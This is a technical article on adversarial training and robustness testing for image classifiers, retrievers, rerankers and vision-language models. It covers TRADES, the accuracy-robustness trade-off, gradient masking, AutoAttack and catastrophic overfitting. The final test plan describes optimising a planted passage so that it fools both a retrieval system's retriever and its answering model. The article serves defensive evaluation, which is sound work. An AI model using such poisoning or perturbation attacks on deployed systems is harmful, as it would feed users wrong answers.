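$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(\bar R_{-i}-R_i\big)\,\nabla_\delta \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x,\delta)$$

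R̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other answers, and π_θ gives the probability of answer y_i to prompt x. An answer that scored below the others gets a positive weight, so a step along ĝ makes bad answers more likely. PIRL takes four such steps with four answers each, and after every step it projects δ back into an L2 ball with a radius of 10% of the median length of an instruction embedding. Because PIRL searches only once in every four updates, training takes about 25% longer than with GRPO.

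Besides the search, PIRL adds a reward that distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one in the wrong format, and a penalty similar to SMART's that keeps the model's output steady under the perturbation. It also trains on five wordings of the instruction. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy with the training instruction and then with reworded ones. DocVQA contains questions about scanned documents, and MathVista contains mathematical questions about pictures.

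| Training | MathVista | PathVQA | DocVQA | Mean change, seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4 → 69.6 | 43.0 → 42.4 | 66.8 → 67.2 | 0.0 |
| GRPO | 70.1 → 65.7 | 48.1 → 41.4 | 69.1 → 66.7 | −2.9 |
| GRPO with five wordings | 70.0 → 69.3 | 45.8 → 43.2 | 68.9 → 68.0 | −1.1 |
| PIRL | 68.6 → 68.9 | 49.3 → 48.5 | 69.5 → 69.7 | −0.1 |

The model had no such weakness before reinforcement learning, so PIRL mostly prevents damage that GRPO causes. The search itself may contribute little. On three sets of exam questions, the full method gained 0.6 points under rewording, while the score of the version without the search did not change. Tang and colleagues treat differences below about 1.5 points as inconclusive and say the experiment does not establish a separate benefit from the perturbations. Training on five actual wordings, which adds almost no overhead, accounts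 for much of the improvement over GRPO.

Tang's group also compared models trained with perturbed pictures, perturbed instructions or both, and tested them against each kind of perturbation. Perturbing the instruction helped with reworded prompts, but the model became robust to altered pictures only when training included perturbed pictures. Changes to the layout of the DocVQA documents lowered the score of every version of the model, including PIRL, by about 20 points.

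### Searching and answering in one system

These experiments each train either a single component or a model that is given its picture. In a system that first searches a collection of pictures and passages, an altered picture's vector determines whether the retriever returns it, and its pixels then affect the answer. If the retriever and the answering model share an encoder, one perturbation might change both the retrieval and the answer.

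Training the retriever and the answering model against a single loss is difficult because the retriever passes on only a few items. A picture is either among those items or not, so the gradient of the answer's loss gives no guidance on how to get it included. The contrastive loss does, so a designer can use it to train the retriever and train the answering model with its own loss, starting both from the same robust encoder. The test attacks should still target the whole system, since a picture altered to rank highly may differ from one altered to change an answer, and an attacker needs a picture that does both.

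## Setting the strength and counting the cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. Mądry and colleagues' network lost about eight points on CIFAR-10, and LLaVA also lost accuracy on unaltered pictures. Reader models and text retrievers more often gain accuracy, as RoBERTa did with PQAT. A designer controls the strength of the training through the radius and the weight that the loss gives to perturbed inputs. Choosing either sensibly requires some idea of why ordinary accuracy falls.

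### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, designed an artificial task that no classifier can solve both very accurately and very robustly. Mądry was one of the co-authors, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2019. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

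$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first feature is strong. If p is 0.95, it alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The other features are weak, because each is a random number whose mean is shifted only slightly towards the label. If η is 0.03, each weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging 10,000 of them reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely on that average.

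An attacker who can move every feature by 2η, or 0.06, shifts the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and it now points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same attack barely affects the strong feature, which would have to move by more than 1 to change sign. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for any classifier facing an attacker with at least this radius,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{clean error}$$

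With p at 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 1% clean error can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

In 95 of 100 typical inputs, the strong feature and the weak features are all right. In the other five, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. When the attacker reverses the weak features of the 95, the strong and weak features conflict in those inputs too, and the classifier cannot distinguish them from the original five. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get only one of the original five wrong, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of all conflicts. It therefore gets at most 19 of the 95 attacked inputs right, which limits its accuracy under attack to 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

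Tsipras and colleagues also proved what each kind of training produces for one type of linear classifier when the weak features are slightly more informative. Ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% for both, a drop of more than four points in clean accuracy.

This result depends on assumptions that may not hold for real data. It assumes that no feature that survives the attack predicts the label with accuracy above p, so no classifier can be both robust and nearly perfect on this task, however much training data it has. It also assumes that the attacker can move all the weak features at once, each by at least twice its average. If the radius were only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack. This is more accurate than the strong feature, so even a robust classifier should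 keep using the weak ones.

Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The ordinary classifier used even weakly correlated features, and the robust one did not. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), Ilyas and colleagues later attributed the conflict in real images to the same cause, features that help on ordinary inputs but that a small perturbation can change.

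### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a perturbation within the radius can push across its decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results divide as follows, assuming that PGD found every perturbation that works and never turned a wrong prediction into a right one.

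| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| With PGD examples | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |

PGD training added about 8 points of natural error and removed about 50 points of boundary error. Plain PGD training offers no direct way to choose a different balance at the same radius, because its loss contains only perturbed inputs. Zhang and Xing's method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

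$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term trains the model to give the correct label y on the original input. The second is a smoothness penalty like SMART's, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight β, written as 1/λ in the paper, sets the balance between the two terms. The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 network under a 20-step PGD attack with a radius of about 8.

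| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight β rises, each point of robustness gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and improves accuracy under attack by 18.2, while raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and improves accuracy under attack by only 1.0. On the much easier MNIST digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of weights.

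Changing the loss can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. On the larger network that Mądry and colleagues had used, TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for PGD training under the same kind of attack. Raising the weight to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 84.9% and increased robust accuracy to 56.6%.

### A version for ranking

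In *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, Y.-A. Liu and colleagues applied the same division to search. Natural ranking error is the share of documents that the model puts in the wrong position. Boundary ranking error is the share that it puts in the right position but that an attacker could move with a permitted edit. They proved that the boundary error is never larger than the share of documents that such an edit can move at all. A model can therefore reduce it by keeping its ranking the same before and after the attack, even when nobody has labelled the documents. Their loss is

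$$L = \lambda L_{\text{nat}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

L_nat is a contrastive loss like the one used for retrievers. L_adv compares the model's ranking of the original candidates with its ranking after the attacker edits some of them. The paper sets λ to 0.5, and a larger value would favour ordinary ranking.

They tried three ways of comparing the rankings. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores, which they considered too lenient. If the last document jumps to the top, every other document moves down by only one place, so the overall change looks small even though a searcher now sees the wrong result first. The other two, ListNet and ListMLE, compare whole orderings. If s_j is the score after the attack of the document that originally ranked j-th, ListMLE with exponential weights uses

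$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\ln\prod_{j}\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k\ge j}e^{s_k}}$$

The product is the probability of drawing the documents in their original order when each draw favours higher scores. For three documents scoring 3, 2 and 1, this loss is 0.72. If an attack raises the last score to 4, the loss rises to 3.53.

The training attack perturbs text rather than embeddings, replacing up to 20 words of a document with synonyms. It generated such documents for a tenth of the MS MARCO training queries. The table gives the results for a BERT reranker. MRR@10, or mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten. An attack succeeds if the edited document rises in the ranking.

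| Training | Clean MRR@10 | MRR@10 under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| Perturbation-invariant, KL | 0.386 | 0.369 | 41.2% |
| Perturbation-invariant, ListNet | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |
| Perturbation-invariant, ListMLE | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3% |

Plain adversarial training lowered the clean score, while all three versions of the new method raised it slightly and resisted the attack better. Two other rerankers showed the same pattern. Since plain adversarial training also used attacked documents, the improvement probably comes from the new method's loss function. However, the test used the same synonym attack that produced the training documents, and Y.-A. Liu and colleagues name other attacks as future work. Changing λ gave diminishing returns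 similar to those of TRADES. Very low values noticeably lowered the clean score and added little robustness, while very high values noticeably lowered robustness and added little to the clean score.

### Whether the trade-off is inevitable

Hongyang Zhang, first author on the TRADES paper, also co-wrote the best-known argument that the trade-off is avoidable, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020). The paper measured how far apart images with different labels are. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two such images differ by at least 54 steps out of 255 in some pixel value. The usual attack radius is 8, so an attacker would have to move each image more than three times as far before the two could meet. Images with different labels were also far enough apart in MNIST and a subset of ImageNet. The same was true of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers,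 after the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

They then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to radius r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An input moved by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other, so the answer doesn't change.

This is a reply to Tsipras and colleagues, whose artificial classes overlap. Numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves can take any value under either label, and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong label. Zhang and Xing's example of the conflict has the same limitation. It divides a line into strips of width ε with alternating labels, so an attacker can always reach a strip with the other label. If real classes are well separated, neither example describes them.

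The proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but training still has to find it. The classifier in the proof is defined using every possible member of each class, while training uses only a sample, and a new picture of a dog may be closer to a training picture of a cat than to any training picture of a dog. Yang and Rashtchian acknowledge that separation in the recorded images does not guarantee perfect results on all images. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that a perfect robust classifier might exist while current models still rely on fragile features and lose accuracy when training removes them. The remaining dispute is largely about whether better training can prevent that loss.

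Measurements by Yang and Rashtchian suggest that dropout can recover part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 99.8% accurate on training images but only 83.5% accurate on test images. Under attack, it was 93.5% accurate on training images and 43.5% on test images, so much of its resistance did not carry over to new images. Adding dropout to PGD training raised clean test accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2% and left robust accuracy about the same. With TRADES at a weight of 6, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. Ordinary training reached 93.8% on clean test images, so most of the loss in clean accuracy remained.

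Larger models and more data have helped more. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, with ordinary classifiers. The best CIFAR-10 model was 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a radius of 8. It beats Mądry and colleagues' network by 6 points on clean images and by almost 30 under attack, even though AutoAttack is generally stronger than the attack used on their network. The newest models on RobustBench date from 2024, so unlisted ones may do better.

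The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.7% accuracy on clean images, while all 98 averaged 87.5%. Better methods, more data and larger networks can evidently raise clean and robust accuracy together. Robust models still lose some clean accuracy compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and the table gives the average loss.

| Images | Radius | Average loss of clean accuracy |
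|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 17.5 points |

About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody has published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. Among CIFAR-10 models with an exact match at the L∞ radius of 8, the smallest drop in accuracy was 2.2 points. Only two of the 184 models with any match were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

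Accuracy under attack may also have a limit that better training cannot overcome. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and estimated that accuracy would level off below 100% even with more computation. People also misclassified many of the altered pictures that the network got wrong, apparently because the attack had changed what those pictures showed. This weakens the argument from separation, because an altered picture can become ambiguous long before it reaches a recorded picture from another class.

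Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained BERT-style retrievers of many sizes and concluded that more data mainly helps robustness, while a larger model mainly helps ordinary ranking. Their robustness measure includes performance on unfamiliar subjects as well as under attack. The conclusion about model size fits their Chinese results better than their English ones. In English, the fitted curves for ordinary ranking and for unfamiliar subjects are almost identical.

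They estimated that improving both measures by 10% over a retriever with seven billion parameters would take about 175 billion parameters and ten times as much training data. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on curves from models with at most 87 million parameters. They also suggest a less resource-intensive approach, adjusting the weights of the ordinary and robust terms throughout training, which they report made scaling as much as 2.5 times as efficient.

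### Why text models often gain accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues found that image classifiers lost clean accuracy even when each adversarial training batch included unaltered pictures. The loss therefore isn't simply a result of training only on perturbed images, as Mądry and colleagues did, rather than on both original and perturbed inputs, as many methods for text do.

#### Smaller radii

Text models usually train with weaker perturbations than image models. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 8 is about a seventh of the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. Embedding perturbations usually cover a much smaller fraction of the distance to another word.

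Results from Tamber and colleagues' retriever support this explanation because only the radius varied. Loss on unaltered development questions fell from 0.879 without perturbations to 0.874 at the smallest radius and 0.860 at the medium one, but at the largest it rose to 0.883, worse than without perturbations. The artificial task also supports the explanation, since a robust classifier need not discard useful features when the attacker is weak enough.

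A small radius by itself can explain why a model loses little ordinary accuracy, but not the gain, because adversarial training with a radius of zero is the same as ordinary training.

#### Regularisation on limited data

Perturbed inputs may act as additional training examples and keep a model from overfitting a small dataset. Tsipras and colleagues tested this on images by varying the number of training examples. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. The gain shrank as they added more examples, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

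Several results on text fit this pattern. FreeLB helped on the small RTE task, and the gains Yang and colleagues reported in 2019 were largest on passages with many rare words. Random noise sometimes worked as well as an adversarial search, which makes sense if the benefit comes from regularisation and not from resisting attacks.

But text models also gained on large datasets. SMART helped on MNLI, and Tamber and colleagues' retriever improved even though its training data included MS MARCO. Whether data counts as limited may depend on the size of the model and the difficulty of the task. A direct test would be to train the same reader on a tenth, a third and all of SQuAD at the same radius. Nobody appears to have published this experiment as of October 2026.

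Adversarial training does not always regularise. In Yang and Rashtchian's results, training at the usual image radius widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 6 points to 16, whereas a regulariser should narrow it. The regularisation explanation therefore works for text only in combination with small perturbations.

#### Perturbations that keep the meaning

If every input within the radius has the same correct answer as the original, adversarial training never trains the model on a wrong answer. This is probably true of embedding perturbations too small to turn one word into another. Image perturbations sometimes change the correct answer, judging by the altered CIFAR-10 pictures that people misidentify.

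Preserving the meaning of the text is not enough to raise the clean score. Y.-A. Liu and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, which should preserve the meaning, but plain adversarial training still lowered the clean scores of all three neural rerankers they trained. Some replacements may have changed the meaning anyway, since Wu and colleagues found in 2020 that replacing words often does. But training with the perturbation-invariant loss on the same kind of replacements raised the clean score, so the choice of loss must matter too.

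The most plausible account combines the explanations, in that small perturbations limit the drop in ordinary accuracy and keep the answers correct, while regularisation produces the gain. The input need not be text. VILLA gained ordinary accuracy from perturbed image vectors, whereas LLaVA lost it when training altered the pixels. The evidence is still indirect, because image classifiers often train from scratch while most of these text models start from a pretrained one, and that difference could explain some of the gain.

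### Choosing the radius

A designer can choose the radius in five steps:

1. Train the model without perturbations, using the same data and settings, and repeat the run with different random seeds to see how much the scores vary.
2. Train it at several radii, each about four times the last, starting well below the distance to another word.
3. Measure the loss on unaltered development questions and reject any radius that makes it worse than in the first step.
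4. Compare the clean score on each dataset separately, and reject any radius that lowers an important one by more than the variation between seeds.
5. Attack the remaining models in the way the threat model describes, and choose the smallest radius beyond which robust accuracy hardly improves.

The first step is necessary because a robust model's clean accuracy means little without an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel found that papers on robustness rarely report this comparison. A designer should also repeat the sweep for each new task.

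Development loss is a useful first check. At the largest radius for Tamber and colleagues' retriever, it was a better warning sign than mean nDCG@10, which rose slightly even though performance on Natural Questions fell.

The development loss can also improve while retrieval scores fall. When Tamber and colleagues trained the retriever on HotFlip replacements at the highest strength, the loss improved from 0.879 to 0.878, but the mean score fell from 57.0 to 56.3. The score on HotpotQA fell from 69.7 to 66.5, even though HotpotQA was one of the training datasets. Checking the score on each dataset separately catches both failures.

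The last increase in radius may add almost no robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports such a case for ReBAT, a method for training robust image classifiers. Raising the training radius from 8 to 10 partway through training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

Some papers rank methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, as *Robust Alignment* (2026) does. This amounts to assuming that attackers alter half of all inputs. If they alter a share q, the overall accuracy is

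$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

By this measure, raising the TRADES weight from 0.1 to 1 is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than 19% of inputs, and raising it from 1 to 5 only if they alter more than 47%. Few question answering systems are likely to face so many attacks, so a small radius is a sensible default. A stronger setting makes sense when a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake. If it does ten times as much harm, the thresholds fall to about 2% and 8%.

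## Testing whether the trained model is more robust

An attack can fail because no change within the attacker's limits fools the model, or because the attack didn't find one that does. Both kinds of failure raise robust accuracy equally, so a weak attack makes any model look robust. Training can also disrupt the gradients that an attack follows without making the model harder to fool.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

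PGD finds strong perturbations only if the gradient points towards higher loss. If the gradient is zero, random or misleading, the search fails even though perturbations that fool the model still exist, a problem called gradient masking. *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (Athalye et al., 2018) traced the apparent robustness of several defences for image classifiers to this problem. Some defences included an operation such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others altered the input at random, or made the gradient vanish or explode during backpropagation. An attacker who knows the defence can often bypass it, for example by averaging the gradient over many random versions of the input.

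Image researchers responded by standardising the attack. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks that need no manual tuning, and it counts a model as robust on an image only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and a third searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth changes random squares of the image and keeps those changes that bring the model closer to an error. It needs no gradient, so it can succeed where gradient masking stops the others.

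AutoAttack was built for classifiers, but LLaVA generates text. For LLaVA, Malik and colleagues compared a single attack with their stronger sequence of attacks. The single attack ran for 100 steps at half precision against one reference answer per question. The table gives question answering accuracy at a radius of 8/255.

| Image encoder and training | Single attack | Sequence of attacks |
|---|---|---|
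| Original CLIP | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-H | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial instruction tuning | 34.0% | 30.2% |

FARE and AdvXL-H looked equally robust under the single attack but differed by seven points under the sequence. The single attack also understated the benefit of adversarial instruction tuning, showing a gain of 1.5 points compared with 4.3 under the sequence.

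A weak attack can be spotted without running a stronger one if accuracy rises with the radius. The larger radius includes every perturbation in the smaller one, so accuracy under the worst perturbation cannot rise. On TextVQA, the original CLIP's accuracy under the single attack was 6.2% at a radius of 4 and 6.5% at a radius of 8. The difference is tiny, but the sequence reduced accuracy to zero, so the single attack was clearly missing perturbations that cause errors.

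Malik's group also retested a defence that changes only the prompt, for example by warning the model that someone may have altered the picture. Earlier work had reported gains under the single attack, but under the sequence of attacks the gains for the original CLIP were marginal.

### Overconfidence in text models

Masking can also defeat attacks that use no gradients, as Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. TextFooler needs to see the model's probabilities change when it deletes a word. Suppose a classifier scores "positive" 4 higher than "negative", which gives "positive" a probability of 0.982. If deleting a word reduces the lead to 3, the probability falls to 0.953, and the attacker learns that the word matters.

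Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 100 leaves every review's label the same, but the leads become 400 and 300, and the computer rounds both probabilities to 1. TextFooler then has to guess because the probability it measures doesn't change.

Raina and colleagues did this deliberately to a DeBERTa model they had trained to classify film reviews. They then found that some training methods have the same effect by accident, because of a step that normalises gradients during training. This step is separate from the normalisation inside the PGD search, since it also made models overconfident in ordinary training, which has no search.

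To undo the masking, they divided the model's scores by a number, the temperature, chosen to make the model's probabilities fit held-out reviews. They attacked this recalibrated copy and gave the resulting texts to the original model. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which score is highest, so any text that fools the copy also fools the original.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average confidence | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, recalibrated |
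|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 97.1% | 17.8% | – |
| Ordinary, scores scaled up afterwards | 89.0% | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, with normalised gradients | 88.6% | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 97.6% | 19.9% | – |
| PGD, with normalised gradients | 88.6% | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

The last model appears to be three times as robust as the first, but the advantage disappears with recalibration. PGD training without the normalisation step did bring an improvement of two to six points on each of four attacks.

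Raina's group got a larger gain with less compute by training with a temperature of 200, which forces the model to push its scores for the two labels further apart. With normalised gradients but no adversarial search, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% after recalibration. Adding PGD gave 24.6%, so the search brought no further benefit against this attack.

An extractive reader also turns scores into probabilities, so anyone who attacks one should recalibrate it first. Retrievers return a cosine, which text-editing attacks can use directly, but an embedding attack on the contrastive loss could still have too little gradient to follow. At a temperature of 0.01, a relevant passage that scores 0.2 higher than each negative is about 500 million times as probable as each one, so the loss is almost flat. Increasing the negative's score minus the relevant passage's score is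 a safer objective for the attack.

### Training failures and their signs

#### Catastrophic overfitting

A model trained on one-step perturbations can suddenly lose its resistance to multi-step attacks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows this happening around the thirteenth pass through the training data. Accuracy under FGSM, the one-step attack used in training, jumped on both training and test images, while accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped sharply. A developer who tested only with FGSM would therefore think the model had become more robust.

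*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some one-step perturbations lower the loss instead of raising it, and that a few of these appear before the collapse, which makes them an early sign of it. This can happen when the loss rises early in the step and then falls below its starting value. The model then resists the full step but not smaller ones, and an attack with shorter steps can stop where the loss is highest. Penalising these abnormal examples prevented the collapse. Any method that trains on both the original and the perturbed input already computes both losses, so it can count these examples with almost no extra computation.

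Two papers from 2020 offered other remedies for image classifiers. *Fast is better than free*, by Wong and colleagues, started each one-step search from a random perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the network so that its gradients at the original and perturbed inputs would point in similar directions.

The risk matters for text because SMART, ALUM and the retrievers that Tamber and colleagues trained all use one-step searches. The most relevant evidence is in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024). Before training BERT with one-step perturbations of its embeddings, they compared one-step and multi-step perturbations on 1,000 film reviews. The two had the same sign in over 90% of their entries, which suggests that the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation radius. That would make catastrophic overfitting unlikely. But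 they measured the agreement on models with ordinary or multi-step training, whereas catastrophic overfitting affects models with one-step training.

Their one-step model also did well against attacks on real text. On QNLI, which is derived from SQuAD, it was 48.3% accurate under TextFooler, compared with 5.3% for ordinary BERT and 28.1% for BERT trained with five-step PGD. On film reviews, the three figures were 70.8%, 24.5% and 26.3%. A collapsed model would probably not have done this well, but they did not test for collapse directly by trying a multi-step attack on the embeddings.

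The comparison has other weaknesses. The figures for ordinary and five-step training come from an earlier paper, and the one-step model trained for 30 passes through the data, while the five-step model trained for 10. The gain on film reviews is also about as large as the one that disappeared when Raina's group recalibrated their models. Long training can make a classifier overconfident, so Yang, Liu and He's model needs the same check. Its accuracy under a gradient-based text attack was 46.8%, compared with 0.4% for ordinary BERT, but overconfidence can hinder that kind of attack too.

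#### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues (2020) described a slower failure in image classifiers. As training continues, accuracy under attack peaks and then falls on held-out images, while it keeps rising on the training images. Clean accuracy may keep improving, so measuring it doesn't reveal the failure. The simplest remedy is to attack a development set during training and keep the version of the model that does best.

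There is only weak evidence that training for too long makes text models less robust. When Yang, Liu and He trained for 10, 20, 30 and 40 passes, accuracy on film reviews attacked with TextFooler fell slightly after 30, while clean accuracy hardly changed. They attributed the fall to overfitting, as the perturbations became too similar from one pass to the next. But they attacked only 800 reviews, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the fall could be due to chance. On QNLI and a set of news articles, robustness was still rising slowly.

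Most fine-tuning is much shorter. Tamber and colleagues trained their retriever for at most two passes over the training data and their reranker for one, which leaves little time for robust overfitting. However, they decided when to stop training the retriever by its loss on unaltered questions, which would not have revealed such overfitting.

#### Overfitting the attack's limit

A model can also score better on a robustness test because of how the test measures the size of a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues, working on video, speech and text, limited each perturbation to a fraction λ of the size of the features it altered. One variant of their training penalised the product of the feature and gradient sizes. A model can reduce this penalty by shrinking its features, which also shrinks the perturbation the attacker may use.

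With λ at 0.5, fifty times the training strength, this variant was 73% to 76% accurate under PGD on the features, nearly as accurate as on clean inputs. Such a small loss is suspicious when the perturbation is half the size of the features. When Zhang's group attacked the inputs instead, with λ at 0.1, accuracy fell to between 3% and 30%, depending on the training method. Their recommended version, which penalises only the gradient, did worse than this variant under the feature attack but better under the input attack, with all four training methods. The input attack could produce values outside the normal range, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the scores.

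### How hard the attacker tries

A text attack searches through possible edits, and its success depends on how many it can try. Tamber and colleagues measured this on two retrievers, one trained normally and the other trained at the highest strength on rudimentary edits to characters and words. They attacked both with edits of that kind, using a small search and a large one. At each step, the small search kept 8 versions of the passage and tried 8 new edits on each, for up to 128 steps. The large search, which they used for their main results, could try 16 times as many candidates over up to 512 steps.

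| Retriever | Success of small search | Success of large search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained on rudimentary edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

When tested with the small search, adversarial training appears to stop 87% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but with the large search the figure is 22%. Tamber's group concluded that weak attacks give a false sense of robustness.

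The number of edits explains much of the difference. Under the large search, attacks averaged 63 edits against the ordinary retriever and 263 against the trained one, counting each failure as 512. Successful attacks alone averaged about 61 and 193 edits. The small search stops at 128 edits, too few for a typical successful attack on the trained retriever.

They count edits as well as successes because the success rate can't distinguish two models once nearly every attack works. But the average number of edits understates robustness when many attacks fail, because a failed attack might have needed far more than 512 edits. Plotting the share of attacks that succeed within 10, 50, 100 or 500 edits would avoid this and let each reader choose a realistic limit.

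The small search may be the more realistic test for some systems, because an attacker may not be able to make 193 edits if a filter rejects garbled pages or the operator limits the number of queries. The result then applies only while those limits are in place.

### A test plan

The comparison needs two models with the same architecture, data and settings, one trained with PGD and one without. The developer should choose the radius and stopping point using development data, then run these tests on data not used for either choice.

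1. Measure clean scores on every dataset separately. This shows what the training gained or cost on ordinary questions, but nothing about robustness.

2. Attack the embeddings or pixels with multi-step PGD from several random starts, at the training radius and at two, four and more times that radius. Adding steps should not raise accuracy, and neither should a larger radius. At a very large radius, accuracy should fall almost to zero. If any of these checks fails, the attack is faulty. If they all pass, the result supports a claim of robustness to small perturbations of this kind, though accuracy under attack remains an upper bound. A large gap between one-step and multi-step accuracy suggests catastrophic overfitting.

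3. Edit the text in ways that the training did not use, such as typos, synonyms, added sentences and copied questions, with both small and large searches. Only this test supports a claim about attackers who type. The claim covers just the kinds of edit and the budget tested. People should check a sample of the edits, because some may really change the answer or make a passage more relevant. Tamber and colleagues suspect this of many single-word swaps that they counted as failures.

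4. Train a third model with random noise in place of the search, scaled to the same length as the PGD perturbations, and give it the same loss and number of updates. If it does as well, the gain may be real but the search did not cause it. Published results on readers disagree about this, so a developer cannot assume the answer. If PGD does better, the extra computation has bought something.

5. Repeat the training with at least five random seeds for each model. A difference well outside the variation between runs is probably due to the method. Accuracy under attack can vary much more than clean accuracy. For Raina's ordinary model with normalised gradients, the reported spread was 0.2 points on clean reviews and 5.0 under TextFooler.

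6. Attack the whole pipeline as well as each component, and count the wrong answers that reach the user. The component tests show where a failure starts, but only the complete test supports a claim about the system. If a planted passage reaches the reader for 80% of questions and changes the answer to half of those, 40% of the answers change. Separate tests cannot supply these two figures, because a single passage has to do both. The retriever's choice of passages would mask a PGD attack on the whole pipeline, so the tester should optimise one passage against the retriever's and reader's losses together, then insert it into the real collection and ask the question.
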